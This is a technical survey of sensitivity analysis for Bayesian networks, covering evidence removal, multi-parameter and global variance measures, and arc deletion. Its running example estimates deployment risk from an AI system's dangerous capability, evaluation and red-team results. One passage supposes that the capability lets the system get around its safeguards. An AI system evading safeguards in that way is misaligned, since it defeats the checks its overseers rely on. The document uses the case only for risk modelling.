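In leave-one-out analysis, the analyst starts with the complete set of findings, removes one, and recalculates the headline risk estimate as if it had never been observed. The analyst then puts the finding back and repeats the process with the next. According to the Utrecht master's thesis *Sensitivity to Evidence in Probabilistic Networks*, researchers have paid far less attention to sensitivity to evidence than to sensitivity to parameters.

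Suppose the developer runs the red-team test and it also comes back clean.

| Findings included | Probability of the capability | Headline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and red-team test | 0.023 | 0.00135 | Deploy |
| Evaluation only | 0.05 | 0.00295 | Deploy |
| Red-team test only | 0.10 | 0.0059 | Delay |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.0118 | Delay |

Without the red-team test, the headline risk estimate roughly doubles but stays below the decision threshold of 0.005. Without the evaluation, it rises to 0.0059, so the developer should delay. A reviewer with time to check only one set of test records should therefore check the evaluation's.

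*Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Jensen, 2013, first presented in 1995) formally defines three terms for this kind of analysis. A finding or group of findings is important if removing it reduces the probability of the hypothesis by more than a chosen fraction. A group is sufficient if it alone makes the hypothesis almost as probable as all the findings together do. A finding is crucial if it belongs to every sufficient group.

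These definitions suit findings that support the hypothesis. Clean tests are evidence against harm, so removing the evaluation multiplies the probability of harm by 4.4. Jensen's test for importance misses this because it detects only a fall in probability. Kjærulff counts changes in either direction, which makes the evaluation clearly important. But if the analyst takes "no harm" as the hypothesis, removing the evaluation lowers the hypothesis's probability only from 0.9987 to 0.9941. That change is less than half a percent, so the evaluation would count as redundant under the 2% cut-off in Kjærulff's wet-lawn example. For a rare catastrophe, it is safer to call a group of findings sufficient if it leads to the same decision as the full set. On that definition, the evaluation is sufficient by itself, the red-team test isn't, and the evaluation is crucial.

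Removing findings one at a time can also hide dependence between them. Suppose the red team had rerun the evaluation, so that the two results always agreed. The headline estimate would be 0.00295 with both results or either one, so neither would appear to matter in a leave-one-out table. Removing both would raise the estimate to 0.0118. Mr Holmes's dry neighbours have the same effect on a smaller scale. Without one, the probability falls only to 0.988, but without both it falls to 0.51. An analyst should therefore also remove groups of findings that could be wrong for the same reason, such as all the results from one laboratory or all those based on the developer's own account.

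Checking every possible group of findings soon becomes impractical, because each additional finding doubles the number of groups. Jensen found a way to check many of the useful groups with little computation. The standard algorithm multiplies each finding into the network's tables, and once a finding has turned an entry into zero, the program can't recover the old value. Jensen's method leaves the original tables unchanged and stores each finding separately, so the program can omit any single finding by multiplying the remaining pieces together. He estimates that this very seldom takes more than twice as long as the standard method.

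The analyst can use the same stored pieces to see what would happen if a finding were replaced with its opposite. The headline would have been 0.0142 if the red-team test had flagged the capability while the evaluation stayed clean, and 0.038 if the evaluation had flagged it while the red-team test stayed clean. In both cases the developer should delay. Removing a finding is the right check when the test may never have been valid, for example because it was run on an earlier version of the system, and replacing it is the right check when somebody may have copied the result down wrongly.

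A further check looks for findings that fit badly together. For two findings, Kjærulff's conflict measure is:

conflict = ln [P(e₁) P(e₂) / P(e₁, e₂)]

A positive value means the findings occur together less often than they would if unrelated. A clean evaluation has a probability of 0.8 and a red-team flag 0.2, but the two occur together with a probability of only 0.10, so the measure is ln(0.8 × 0.2 / 0.10) = 0.47. That could indicate an error in one of the tests, or only an unusual case. In another of Kjærulff's examples, Mr Holmes's burglar alarm goes off although his seismometer shows no earthquake, and the measure is 3.0. He then sees heavy rain, which raises the probability of a flood from 0.006 to 0.99 and explains the alarm.

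When both test results are clean, they agree, so the measure is slightly negative (−0.09). It would not reveal the error if both tests had missed the capability or someone had misread both logs.

### Parameter errors in a test that nobody has run yet

Renooij and van der Gaag introduced scenario sensitivity for a developer who is deciding whether to commission a test but doubts its error rates. It measures how much an error in a parameter would change the effect of evidence that hasn't been observed yet.

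They work with naive Bayesian networks, in which the only arcs run from a single class variable to each observable feature. Their example is a version of the oesophageal cancer network, with the stage of the cancer as the class and the test results as features. For one patient, the findings so far give a probability of 0.61 for stage IVA, 0.19 for stage IIA and 0.11 for stage IVB. Doctors could also scan the liver for secondary tumours. The scan is positive with probability 0.69 at stage IVB and 0.05 at every other stage. A positive scan would multiply the probability of stage IVB by 5.7, from 0.11 to 0.63, and make it the most likely stage.

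To find out what happens if 0.69 is wrong, Renooij and van der Gaag write the ratio of the new probability to the old one as a function of that parameter, x. Before the scan, x has no effect on the probability of stage IVB, so the old probability is a constant. The ratio is therefore the ordinary sensitivity function, calculated as if the scan had already come back positive, divided by 0.11:

ratio = (1 / 0.11) × x / (x + 0.41)

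Even if the scan detected every stage IVB cancer, a positive result could make that stage at most 6.4 times as likely as before. Stage IVA would remain the most likely stage after a positive scan only if the detection rate, x, were below about 0.28. The doctors can therefore interpret a positive scan without knowing the detection rate very precisely.

The capability and its two tests also form a naive Bayesian network, so the developer can run the same analysis before paying for the red team. After the clean evaluation, a clean red-team result would reduce the headline estimate from 0.00295 to 0.00135 if the detection rate is 0.60, but only to 0.0023 if it is 0.30. A flag would reverse the decision unless the detection rate was below 0.18 or the false-alarm rate was above 0.34. Uncertainty about the red team's skill therefore affects how reassuring a clean result would be, but has much less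 effect on what the developer should do after a flag.

Most of the 2008 paper is about why naive Bayesian classifiers, which choose the most likely class, work well with inaccurate parameters. In these networks, a single calculation of the class probabilities gives every sensitivity function for the class. A feature's parameter can have a sensitivity value above 1 only if the probability of what was observed, given the class, is below 0.25 and the class is neither very likely nor very unlikely after all the findings. For the cancer patient, the prior probability of stage IVA could fall from 0.10 to 0.03, or the probability that a stage IVA patient has a clear chest scan could fall from 0.52 to 0.16, before another stage became more likely.

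These mathematical results cover changes to one parameter at a time, and Renooij and van der Gaag leave changes in several parameters to later work. The results help explain why such classifiers are robust, but when the harm is rare, a stable most likely outcome gives little assurance about the estimated probability of harm.

### Why a ranking is valid for only one set of findings

New findings change the ranking of parameters as well as the ranking of nodes. With only the clean evaluation, c, g and d could each reverse the decision within their plausible ranges. The clean red-team result lowers the headline so much that reversing the decision would require g above 0.43 or d below 0.21, both well outside their ranges. Only c could still reverse the decision, and only above 0.497, at the very top of its range. A reviewer using a list of key assumptions from before the red-team test would still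 check g and d, though neither could now reverse the decision by itself.

Repeating the analysis for every possible set of findings is infeasible for a large network. *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2012, first presented in 2004) gives the example of 25 observable variables with three values each. If any of them may be unobserved, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets of findings (the paper gives 10¹⁴).

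Renooij and van der Gaag therefore looked for limits on the slope that hold whatever the findings are. Chan and Darwiche's limit already implies that a parameter of 0.5, such as h, can never have a slope above 1. For parameters with linear functions, Renooij and van der Gaag found a tighter limit. After the clean evaluation, this limit is 0.0295 for g, whose actual slope is 0.0245.

Their follow-up paper, *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012, first presented in 2005), tightens the limits further by taking into account how the probability of the findings depends on each parameter. The first two passes of Kjærulff and van der Gaag's method already provide this information, whichever output the analyst is studying. The analyst can use it after each new finding to decide which parameters need a full analysis.

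The graph also helps to show what a new finding could change. *Relevance of Evidence in Bayesian Networks* (Meekes, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2015) distinguishes the set of nodes whose parameters could affect the output from the set whose observation could affect it. Every unobserved node in the first set is also in the second, but the reverse isn't true. For instance, after the clean evaluation, the result of a red-team test could move the headline from 0.00295 to 0.00135 or 0.0142, but the test's error rates have no effect on the headline until someone runs the test. Both sets can change with each new finding. In the paper's eight-node example, one of the three findings and its node's parameters have no effect on the output, but those parameters become relevant if someone observes a neighbouring variable.

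A node can also be highly informative when there is no doubt about its parameters. The assessor who had watched thousands of trials was sure that the safeguard fails one time in ten. Learning whether it will fail in this deployment still removes 7.4% of that assessor's variance of harm before the evaluation, the same as for the assessor who had seen no trials. The measure uses only the average failure rate of 0.10, so it can't show which assessor would benefit from more testing.

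The evaluation is the opposite case. Its clean result is already known, so observing that node can add nothing more, and it drops out of a ranking of possible findings. But a different value for its detection rate d could still reverse the decision, and someone who used Netica's ranking to decide which numbers to check would overlook d.

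## Many parameters together, 2000 to 2024

In the running example, raising the safeguard's failure rate g from 0.10 to 0.30 increases the headline from 0.00295 to 0.00785. Raising h, the probability of harm after a failure, from 0.50 to 0.80 increases it from 0.00295 to 0.00445. Adding these two increases to the original headline gives 0.00935, but raising both parameters together gives 0.01235. The extra 0.003 arises because h matters only when the safeguard fails, and at g = 0.30 the safeguard fails three times as often. Neither a one-way sensitivity function nor a tornado diagram shows this interaction.

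### Functions of several parameters

If only g and h vary, the headline is:

f(g, h) = 0.0005 − 0.0005g + 0.05gh

The last term produces the interaction. Its coefficient times the two changes, 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30, is the missing 0.003. For any two parameters x and y in different tables, the general form is:

f(x, y) = (c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃xy) / (d₀ + d₁x + d₂y + d₃xy)

With n parameters, the sensitivity function has one constant in the numerator and one in the denominator for every subset of the parameters, or up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ constants in total. The six parameters of the running example could need 128 constants, but only ten are nonzero because the network has so few arcs. Twenty parameters could need more than two million. Bolt and Renooij, in *Local Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Multiple Simultaneous Parameter Shifts*, estimate that the best general algorithm needs roughly 2ⁿ/n passes through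 the network, or about 52,000 for twenty parameters.

An analyst who wants only the worst case doesn't need the full function. As any single parameter rises, the headline either always rises or always falls, so its highest value occurs when every parameter is at one end of its range. Six parameters have 64 such combinations, and in the running example 23 of them put the headline above the threshold of 0.005. Some combinations are much less likely than others, so 23 in 64 isn't the probability of exceeding the threshold. With 55 parameters, the analyst would have to check about 36 million billion combinations.

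### Changes within one table

The function is much simpler if all the parameters come from the same table. No combination of states uses two entries from one table, so the terms that multiply parameters together disappear. Chan and Darwiche used this in 2004 to find every change to a table that would bring an output to a desired level.

For the table of harm probabilities, the headline reaches 0.005 when h + 9r ≥ 1, where r is the probability of harm despite a working safeguard. Of the many pairs of values that satisfy this condition, Chan and Darwiche choose the one that minimizes the largest change in log-odds. This happens when the odds of both parameters change by the same factor, which here is 2.9, giving h = 0.74 and r = 0.028. Changing r alone would require multiplying its odds by 5.8, and changing h alone would require a factor of 10. Both new values are inside their plausible ranges,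 so a reviewer who doubts the harm table as a whole has good reason to question the decision, even though neither entry could reverse it alone.

In their fire-alarm network, the probability that someone tampered with the alarm is 2.87% given smoke and a report of people leaving. Changing all the entries in the alarm's table together can reduce this to 1%, although the odds of each must change by a factor of about ten. No change to a single entry can do so, and an expert who tried only single changes might wrongly conclude that the table is irrelevant. To reach 2.5%, changing one entry's odds by a factor of 2.7 is enough, but changing the whole table requires a factor of only 1.6.

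Bolt and Renooij distinguish the joint effect of several changes from a synergistic effect, in which one change alters the effect of another. They state that parameters from a single table can't have a synergistic effect. This is true of h and r, where adding the separate effects predicts the combined headline of 0.00625 exactly. It is false when the parameters also affect the probability of the evidence. The evaluation's detection rate d and false-alarm rate a are in the same table, but moving both to the unfavourable ends of their ranges raises the headline to 0.0080, while adding their separate effects predicts 0.0074. The two figures differ because d and a both appear in the function's denominator, even though the function has no product of the two.

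### Why there is no general shortcut

Chan and Darwiche's method can also change several tables at once, but each extra table multiplies the computation time by its size. In *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012, first presented in 2008), Kwisthout and van der Gaag showed that there is almost certainly no fast method that can determine in every case whether any values of a chosen set of parameters could raise an output probability to a given level.

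Kwisthout and van der Gaag proved that tuning a network's parameters is complete for a class of problems called NP^PP. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but finding one is, as far as anyone knows, hard in the worst case. Tuning is harder still because even checking a proposed set of values means calculating a probability from the network, which is itself a hard (PP-complete) problem. The proof turns a logical formula into a network, so a method that always tuned the network quickly would also solve a known hard problem about the formula. The result holds even if every node has two states and at most two parents, and there are no observations.

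Tuning parameters is tractable only when calculating a probability is easy and the number of parameters is small. In a network with at most one path between any two nodes, calculating a probability is easy, but tuning many parameters is still NP-complete. If the parameters come from a few tables for nodes with few parents, tuning is as hard as calculating a probability in a general network. A reviewer can therefore reasonably ask for the worst case over the six or eight most doubtful parameters, but not over every parameter in a large network.

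### Many small changes in one direction

In 2014, Bolt and Renooij published a method for studying small changes in a chosen direction, such as raising g by 0.02 for every 0.03 added to h. Their directional sensitivity value is the rate at which the output changes in that direction. To calculate it, the analyst scales the direction to a length of one, multiplies each parameter's slope by that parameter's component of the scaled direction, and adds the results. They prove that the calculation needs only the ordinary one-way slopes, so it is quick even for hundreds of parameters.

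In their invented medical network, the output is the probability of a brain tumour. Its slope is 0.465 with respect to the probability of metastatic cancer and −0.299 with respect to the probability of severe headaches without a tumour. Lowering the first probability and raising the second by equal amounts gives a directional value of −0.540, steeper than either slope. The steepest possible value is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, here 0.553.

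The steepest value for the six parameters of the running example is 0.056. Almost two-thirds of the sum of squares comes from r, because this measure ignores the parameters' plausible ranges, as a ranking by slope does.

A reviewer would learn more by choosing a direction that reflects the ranges. Bolt and Renooij's "sliced" sensitivity function gives the output along any chosen line, and needs only 2(m + 1) constants for parameters from m tables, or ten in the running example. If all six parameters move the same fraction of the way from their best estimates to the unfavourable ends of their ranges, the headline crosses 0.005 at just over 9%. At that point g is 0.119 instead of 0.10, d is 0.77 instead of 0.80, and h is 0.53 instead of 0.50. Few experts could defend their estimates to that precision, and the tornado diagram did not show that such small changes, made together, would take the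 headline across 0.005.

### All the slopes at once

All these directional calculations start from the slopes. *The YODO algorithm* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2023) computes every slope in a network with the technique that software uses to train neural networks. YODO stands for "You Only Derive Once".

Calculating a probability from a network takes only additions and multiplications. In automatic differentiation, the program performs them once and records each step. It then works backwards through the record, using the chain rule of calculus to find how the result depends on every table entry. This takes about as long as two ordinary calculations, however many parameters there are. When the output is conditional on evidence, the program repeats the procedure for the probability of the evidence. Together, the two runs give all four constants of every one-way sensitivity function.

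Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli tested the method on ten published networks with 20 to 441 nodes, choosing the query at random and averaging three runs. The network with the most parameters, 97,851, took 0.18 seconds, while the slowest, with 19,226, took 16 seconds, so the number of parameters is a poor predictor of running time. By comparison, they estimated that changing each parameter slightly in turn and recalculating would take about two and a half hours for the first network and 41 hours for the second. This baseline is weak, because Kjærulff and van der Gaag's three passes had already removed the need to treat parameters separately. The main practical gain is that the new program is free and runs on standard machine-learning software.

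In one application of fast slopes, they built a network from a questionnaire that 464 people in Italy answered during the lockdown of March 2020. Among respondents who felt very lonely, the network's most likely age group was 25 and over. That conclusion reverses if the overall share of people aged 25 and over is below 0.54 instead of the estimated 0.55. With 464 respondents, the standard error of that share is about 0.023, so sampling error alone could easily reverse the result.

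YODO can also list the pairs of parameters with the steepest combined slope, and doing so took less than two seconds for each network. Each pair's score is computed from its two separate slopes, so the lists don't show interactions. In the running example, g and h together score 0.0250, barely more than the 0.0245 for g alone. Finding the interactions would require a second derivative for every pair, up to ten billion for the largest network. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli acknowledge that the method is local, meaning that it describes only small changes around the best estimates.

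### Shares of the variance

Global sensitivity analysis gives every uncertain parameter a probability distribution and lets them all vary together. Its most common measures are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If f is the headline and x is one parameter, they are:

First-order index = Var over x of [E[f | x]] / Var[f]

Total index = E over the other parameters of [Var[f | the others]] / Var[f]

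The first-order index is the share of the headline's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned x. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned everything except x. It includes the interactions that involve x, so it is never smaller than the first-order index. A parameter with a very small total index can safely stay at its best estimate, so a small total index is a better screening test than a short tornado bar.

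Suppose only g and h are uncertain. As in the calculation of the value of learning g, its value is 1/30 with probability 0.75 or 0.30 with probability 0.25, and h is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.80. The headline then has four possible values:

| g | h | Probability | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.00082 |
| 1/30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.00182 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.00335 |
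| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.01235 |

Alone, g explains 60% of the variance and h explains 17%. The other 23% comes from their interaction, so the total indices are 83% for g and 40% for h.

Each first-order figure is the parameter's slope squared times its variance, divided by the headline's variance. For g, the slope is 0.0245 and the variance is 0.0133, which gives 0.0000080, or 60% of the headline's variance of 0.0000133. This shortcut works whenever the parameters are independent, their averages equal the best estimates and none of them affects the probability of the evidence. Under those conditions, global analysis adds two things to a list of slopes, the uncertainty of each parameter and the interactions between parameters.

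That uncertainty can change the order of the list. The parameter r has the steepest slope, but if it also takes the two possible values used for its EVPPI, it accounts for only about 5% of the variance, including its interactions.

Analysts also calculate Sobol indices for nodes instead of parameters. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) does this for a network built from a German survey of 1,506 people. Its indices are the same variance reduction that Netica reports.

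### Adding the doubts to the network

Pearl argued that a modeller who doubts a probability can represent the doubt as another node. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, also by Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, turns this idea into an algorithm. Each uncertain table entry becomes an extra parent of the node it belongs to, and this parent takes values on a grid from 0 to 1. If the node has more than two states, the other entries adjust by proportional covariation.

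Each extra parent multiplies the size of a node's table. One node in the main example has three ordinary parents and 18 uncertain entries, so its full table would be far too large to store. The algorithm instead stores each such table as a chain of small tables whose product is the full table. To find the variances, it joins two copies of the enlarged network to get the average of the squared output, then sums out the variables exactly, without random simulation.

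They demonstrated the method on a network of 15 nodes and 588 parameters, built from 30,985 responses to a European survey about COVID-19. The output was the probability that a respondent expected serious economic consequences for their country. They treated 55 parameters as uncertain, choosing the one with the steepest slope from each eligible distribution. They gave each a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with a mean equal to the parameter's original value and a variance of 0.02.

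The global and one-at-a-time rankings differed widely. The rank correlation between the slopes and the Sobol indices was 0.507 for first-order indices and 0.461 for total indices. The parameter with the second-steepest slope (0.168) had Sobol indices of only about 0.0001. Another had a total index almost 14 times its first-order index, so nearly all its influence came from interactions. When the output was the probability that someone relied mainly on radio for information, an entry for 18- to 30-year-olds had a slope of 0.161 but Sobol indices below 0.0015.

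Across eight networks, the largest gap between a total and a first-order index was 0.15, in a network for liver disease. The average running time was under a second for half the networks and 13 seconds for the slowest. The paper also reports differences of up to 0.45 between a parameter's total index and its slope, but this comparison means little because the index is a share of variance and the slope is a rate of change.

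The low correlation for first-order indices is also hard to reconcile with the method as described. The outputs had no evidence, and the parameters were independent, with averages at their original values and equal variances. The shortcut therefore applies, so each first-order index should be proportional to the square of the slope, and the two rankings should have a correlation of 1. But in the published table, the entry with the highest first-order index, 0.56, has a slope of 0.0013, while the next has an index of 0.13 and a slope of 0.104. The top parameter given in the text also differs from the one in the table. Either the program used different distributions from those stated in the paper, or an error affected the results. The argument for including interactions is still sound, but these correlations are poor evidence of how often rankings by slope are misleading.

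Giving every parameter the same variance, like moving every tornado input by 10%, also ignores how strong the evidence for each one is. The chosen variance can even be impossible for small probabilities, because a distribution between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.01, the best estimate for r, cannot have a variance above 0.0099. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli note that experts could supply the distributions instead, and a risk model would need them to do so.

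### Dependence on the chosen distributions

A drawback of judged distributions is that different judgements give different indices. The table shows how the shares for g and h change with the analyst's choices. Its last two rows use the judgements of the two assessors who agreed on an average of 0.10 for g but differed in how sure they were.

| What the analyst measures | g alone | h alone | Interaction |
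|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, with the distributions above | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| Logarithm of the headline | 70% | 29% | 2% |
| Whether the headline exceeds 0.005 | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Headline, if g is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| Headline, if g is certainly 0.10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An analyst could therefore rank h above g just by being confident about the safeguard. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the input distributions changed the order of the indices. One remedy it describes is to list several acceptable distributions for each input and calculate the indices for all of them, but this gives experts more distributions to judge. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) instead searches for the small changes to the distributions that change the indices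 most, but assumes that the inputs are independent.

### When the parameters are not independent

Evidence can make parameters dependent even if the analyst judged them separately. Suppose c is either 0.05 or 0.50 and the detection rate d is either 0.50 or 0.95, with averages equal to their best estimates. Before the evaluation, the probability that d is low is one-third, whichever value c has. After a clean result, it is 42% if c is high and 34% if c is low, because a clean result is stronger evidence of a poor test when the system is more likely to be dangerous. Any headline that depends on a test result can have this problem. Because the 2024 method assumes independence, it allows only one uncertain entry for each combination of a node's parents' values.

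When inputs are dependent, Sobol indices can no longer be read as percentages of the variance, and those for interactions can be negative. Shapley effects, a remedy borrowed from game theory, average what an input adds to the explained variance over every order in which someone could learn the inputs. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) notes that these effects always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, even for dependent inputs. If the inputs are independent, each gets its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. That gives g 72% and h 28%.

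After the clean result, with every parameter except c and d fixed, learning c first explains 48% of the variance. Learning d first leaves 76% of the variance, all of which c then explains. The Shapley effect of c is the average of these two shares, 62%, and that of d is the remaining 38%.

Shapley effects require more calculation and are harder to interpret. Each additional input doubles the number of groups to evaluate, and *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) warns of an "enormous computational burden" with many inputs. Analysts reduce this burden by sampling some of the possible orders of the inputs. A Shapley effect also combines influence with correlation. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), it can give a positive share to an input that has no effect on the output. A large Shapley effect doesn't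 guarantee that correcting the input would change the risk estimate.

### Whole distributions and tails

Variance is only one way to summarise uncertainty. Emanuele Borgonovo, a decision scientist, proposed a measure in 2007 that compares whole distributions, and modellers of AI cyber risk have since used it. His delta index is half the average area between the output's distribution and its distribution once someone learns the input x:

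δ = ½ E over x of [∫ |p(y) − p(y | x)| dy]

Here y is the output and p is its probability density. Delta is 0 if the output is independent of the input, and it can't exceed 1. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) points out that delta stays the same if the analyst rescales the output in a way that preserves its order, such as by taking logarithms. The Sobol shares can change. Taking logarithms reduces the interaction between g and h from 23% of the variance to 2%, because the headline is nearly a product of the two and a logarithm turns products into sums.

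*Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends delta to outputs with discrete values, such as the four headlines above. Delta is 0.375 for g and 0.5 for h, the reverse of the Sobol ranking. This reversal reflects a limitation of delta more than the importance of h. Since all four headlines are different, delta depends only on their probabilities and ignores the distances between them. It would still be 0.5 for h if the two possible values of h were 0.499 and 0.501. An analyst who uses delta should therefore give the parameters continuous distributions.

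Continuous distributions make delta harder to calculate. *Bayesian inference of numerical modeling-based morphodynamics* (2025) warns that the calculation can become unsuitable when a model is slow or has many inputs, and instead estimates delta from a random sample. Delta also has no equivalent of dividing variance into separate and shared parts, so *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) calls delta's higher-order versions "cumbersome" to interpret.

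Neither variance nor delta specifically measures an input's effect on the high values that concern a risk analyst. *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) illustrates this with a model that adds two inputs and subtracts two others, all with the same skewed distribution. All four inputs have a Sobol index of 0.25 and a delta of 0.197, but the added inputs have more effect on the output's high values and the subtracted ones have more effect on its low values. Measuring each input's effect on a chosen quantile, such as the 95th percentile, reveals this difference.

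For a risk estimate, one can instead analyse whether the headline exceeds the decision threshold. In the running example, it does so only if g and h are both high, and their interaction accounts for 43% of the variance in this analysis instead of 23%. But simulation becomes inefficient when crossings are rare. If one draw in a thousand crosses the threshold, a million draws yield only about a thousand useful cases.

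Even this version doesn't measure what an answer is worth to the decision-maker. The total index for h is 40%, but learning h alone is worth nothing. Learning it together with g raises the value of information from 0.1425 to 0.184. The same simulations can produce both the Sobol indices and these values with little extra computation, provided someone specifies the loss from harm and the gain from deployment.

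## Testing the arcs as well as the numbers, up to 2026

Every analysis so far has kept the modeller's arcs, which include none from capability to safeguard. Suppose instead that the capability helps the system get around safeguards, so the safeguard fails with probability 0.30 if the capability is present and 0.05 if it is absent. The overall failure rate is still 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10. But only systems with the capability can cause harm, so the headline after a clean evaluation rises from 0.00295 to 0.05 × (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.00785, and the developer should delay.

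Sweeping g up to 0.30 gives the same headline figure, but assumes the safeguard fails 30% of the time on every system. An assessor who had seen thousands of trials on a mixture of systems would rule that out and give g a very narrow range around 0.10. The decision would still be wrong, even though the tornado bar for g would almost disappear and the value of learning g would be zero.

With the new arc, the safeguard fails on 25% of flagged systems and about 6% of clean ones. Varying all six parameters together can't reproduce this difference either, because without the arc the two rates are equal whatever numbers the tables contain.

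Deleting an arc is a special case of changing existing parameters. *A Variational Approach for Approximating Bayesian Networks by Edge Deletion* (2012) notes that a network with a deleted arc has the same probabilities as the full network when the child node's table rows are identical across the states of the removed parent. Adding an arc requires table entries that don't exist yet.

### Deleting an arc

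To test an existing arc, the analyst finds each set of rows in the child node's probability table that differ only in the state of the arc's parent node, replaces each set with a single row, and recalculates the headline risk estimate. The result depends on how the analyst chooses the new rows.

In *Bayesian Network Sensitivity to Arc-Removal*, Renooij (2010) wanted to simplify networks under construction, because experts tend to draw too many arcs. In her example, A has arcs to B and C, which both have arcs to D. D is observed, and the output is the probability of one state of C, originally 0.58. Deleting the arc from A to B leaves one new probability to choose for B.

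| How the analyst chooses the new entry | New entry | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Keep B's overall probability before the evidence | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Average the old entries, weighted by A's probabilities after the evidence | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Use B's own probability after the evidence | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Keep all the probabilities after the evidence as close as possible to the originals | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Keep the output unchanged | 0.49 | 0.58 |

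Renooij's method gives the output as a function of the new entry, so the analyst can see every possible result of the deletion. Here the output could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.63. For nodes with two states, the method needs only the ordinary one-way sensitivity functions.

"Close" in the fourth row refers to Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution P′ is from an original P:

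KL(P, P′) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / P′(v)]

This sum covers every combination of states, so the divergence can be small even when the error in a rare outcome is large. Suppose the analyst starts from the version of the running example in which the safeguard depends on the capability, then deletes that arc. Keeping the overall failure rate at 0.10 returns the headline estimate to 0.00295. Using the failure rate after a clean evaluation, 0.0625, minimises the divergence at only 0.021 bits but cuts the headline estimate by about three-quarters, from 0.00785 to 0.0020. The approximation with the smallest divergence mostly fits harmless systems, because most systems with clean evaluations are harmless.

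Choi, Chan and Darwiche studied deleting arcs as a way to speed up calculation in *On Bayesian Network Approximation by Edge Deletion* (2012, first presented in 2005). They weight the old rows by the parent's probabilities after the evidence, as in the second row of the table. They warn that a divergence can be small before any evidence arrives and "blow up" afterwards. In the barley network, their deletions shrank the largest table in the calculation to 3.5% of its original size, but changed the most likely state of about 17% of the variables. That many changes may be acceptable for a quick diagnosis, but the result is little evidence of how accurate a small risk estimate would be.

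### Measures of arc strength

Arc-strength measures summarise the effect of an arc in one number. The oldest measures covered here use conditional mutual information, the average information the parent gives about the child once the child's other parents are known. As Choi and colleagues explain, researchers showed in the 1990s that this equals the divergence between the original network and the network without the arc, provided the new rows in the child's probability table preserve its probabilities given its remaining parents.

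Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, object that this can hide a strong cause. If one parent is an exact copy of another, it adds no information about the child once the other is known, even if the child responds only to the copy. They instead cut the arc and feed the child random values drawn with the parent's usual frequencies but independently of everything else. They define the arc's strength as the divergence between the original distribution and the new one. They also point out that a set of arcs can have positive strength even if each arc alone has none, so deleting arcs one at a time can miss their combined effect.

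Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, compare the table rows directly. The total variation distance between two rows is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries:

d(p, p′) = ½ Σ |p(x) − p′(x)|

A table's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its rows. The strength of a single arc is the largest distance between any two rows of the child's table that differ in the state of that parent but not in the states of the other parents. It is zero only if the child is independent of that parent given the others.

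The table shows all three measures for the running example with the new arc included, where the headline is 0.00785. Each headline column shows the value after the arc is deleted as the preceding measure assumes.

| Arc | Row distance | Conditional mutual information (bits) | Headline after deletion | Janzing strength (bits) | Headline after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to evaluation | 0.75 | 0.348 | 0.0314 | 0.348 | 0.0314 |
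| Capability to harm | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.0202 | 0.054 | 0.0081 |
| Safeguard to harm | 0.49 | 0.054 | 0.0079 | 0.072 | 0.0030 |
| Capability to safeguard | 0.25 | 0.064 | 0.0030 | 0.064 | 0.0030 |

The new arc is the weakest by row distance but the second strongest by conditional mutual information, and deleting it reverses the decision under either rewriting method. For the arc from safeguard to harm, the result depends on the method. Preserving the overall probability of harm for dangerous systems, 0.157, leaves the headline estimate unchanged. Using random safeguard states instead removes their link with the capability, so the probability falls to 0.059 and the developer would deploy.

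Row distance ignores how often each row applies, so it is easier to estimate early on. Leonelli and colleagues suggest asking experts for a best and a worst case before they fill in a whole table. In their network of 15 variables from a survey of Italian companies, they combined arc strengths along the paths between variables. The resulting ranking of influences on revenue growth correlated at 0.82 with the ranking by mutual information. Their free software, bnmonitor, calculates these measures.

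Leonelli and colleagues prefer total variation partly because divergence depends heavily on very small probabilities. These often matter little to a decision, but they may matter most when the risk is a catastrophe. In the standard teaching network about tuberculosis, visiting Asia raises the risk from 1% to 5%, but the total variation distance between the two rows is only 0.04. Their paper therefore describes tuberculosis as almost independent of the visit, despite the fivefold increase in risk.

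The same paper warns that deleting a whole arc can cause significant changes, and that it is often better to keep the dependence only for some states. In the running example, the safeguard makes no difference to harm from a harmless system but a difference of 0.49 for a dangerous one, so an average of the two would be misleading.

Some programs draw these strengths on the graph. *Trail-Weighted Influence Scores for Approximate Outcome Prediction in Bayesian Networks* (2026) notes that the documentation for GeNIe, the program used in the zero-trust study, describes its "strength of influence" as a tool for visual analysis. A thin arrow on the graph isn't enough reason to delete an arc from a risk model.

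### Adding an arc or a common cause

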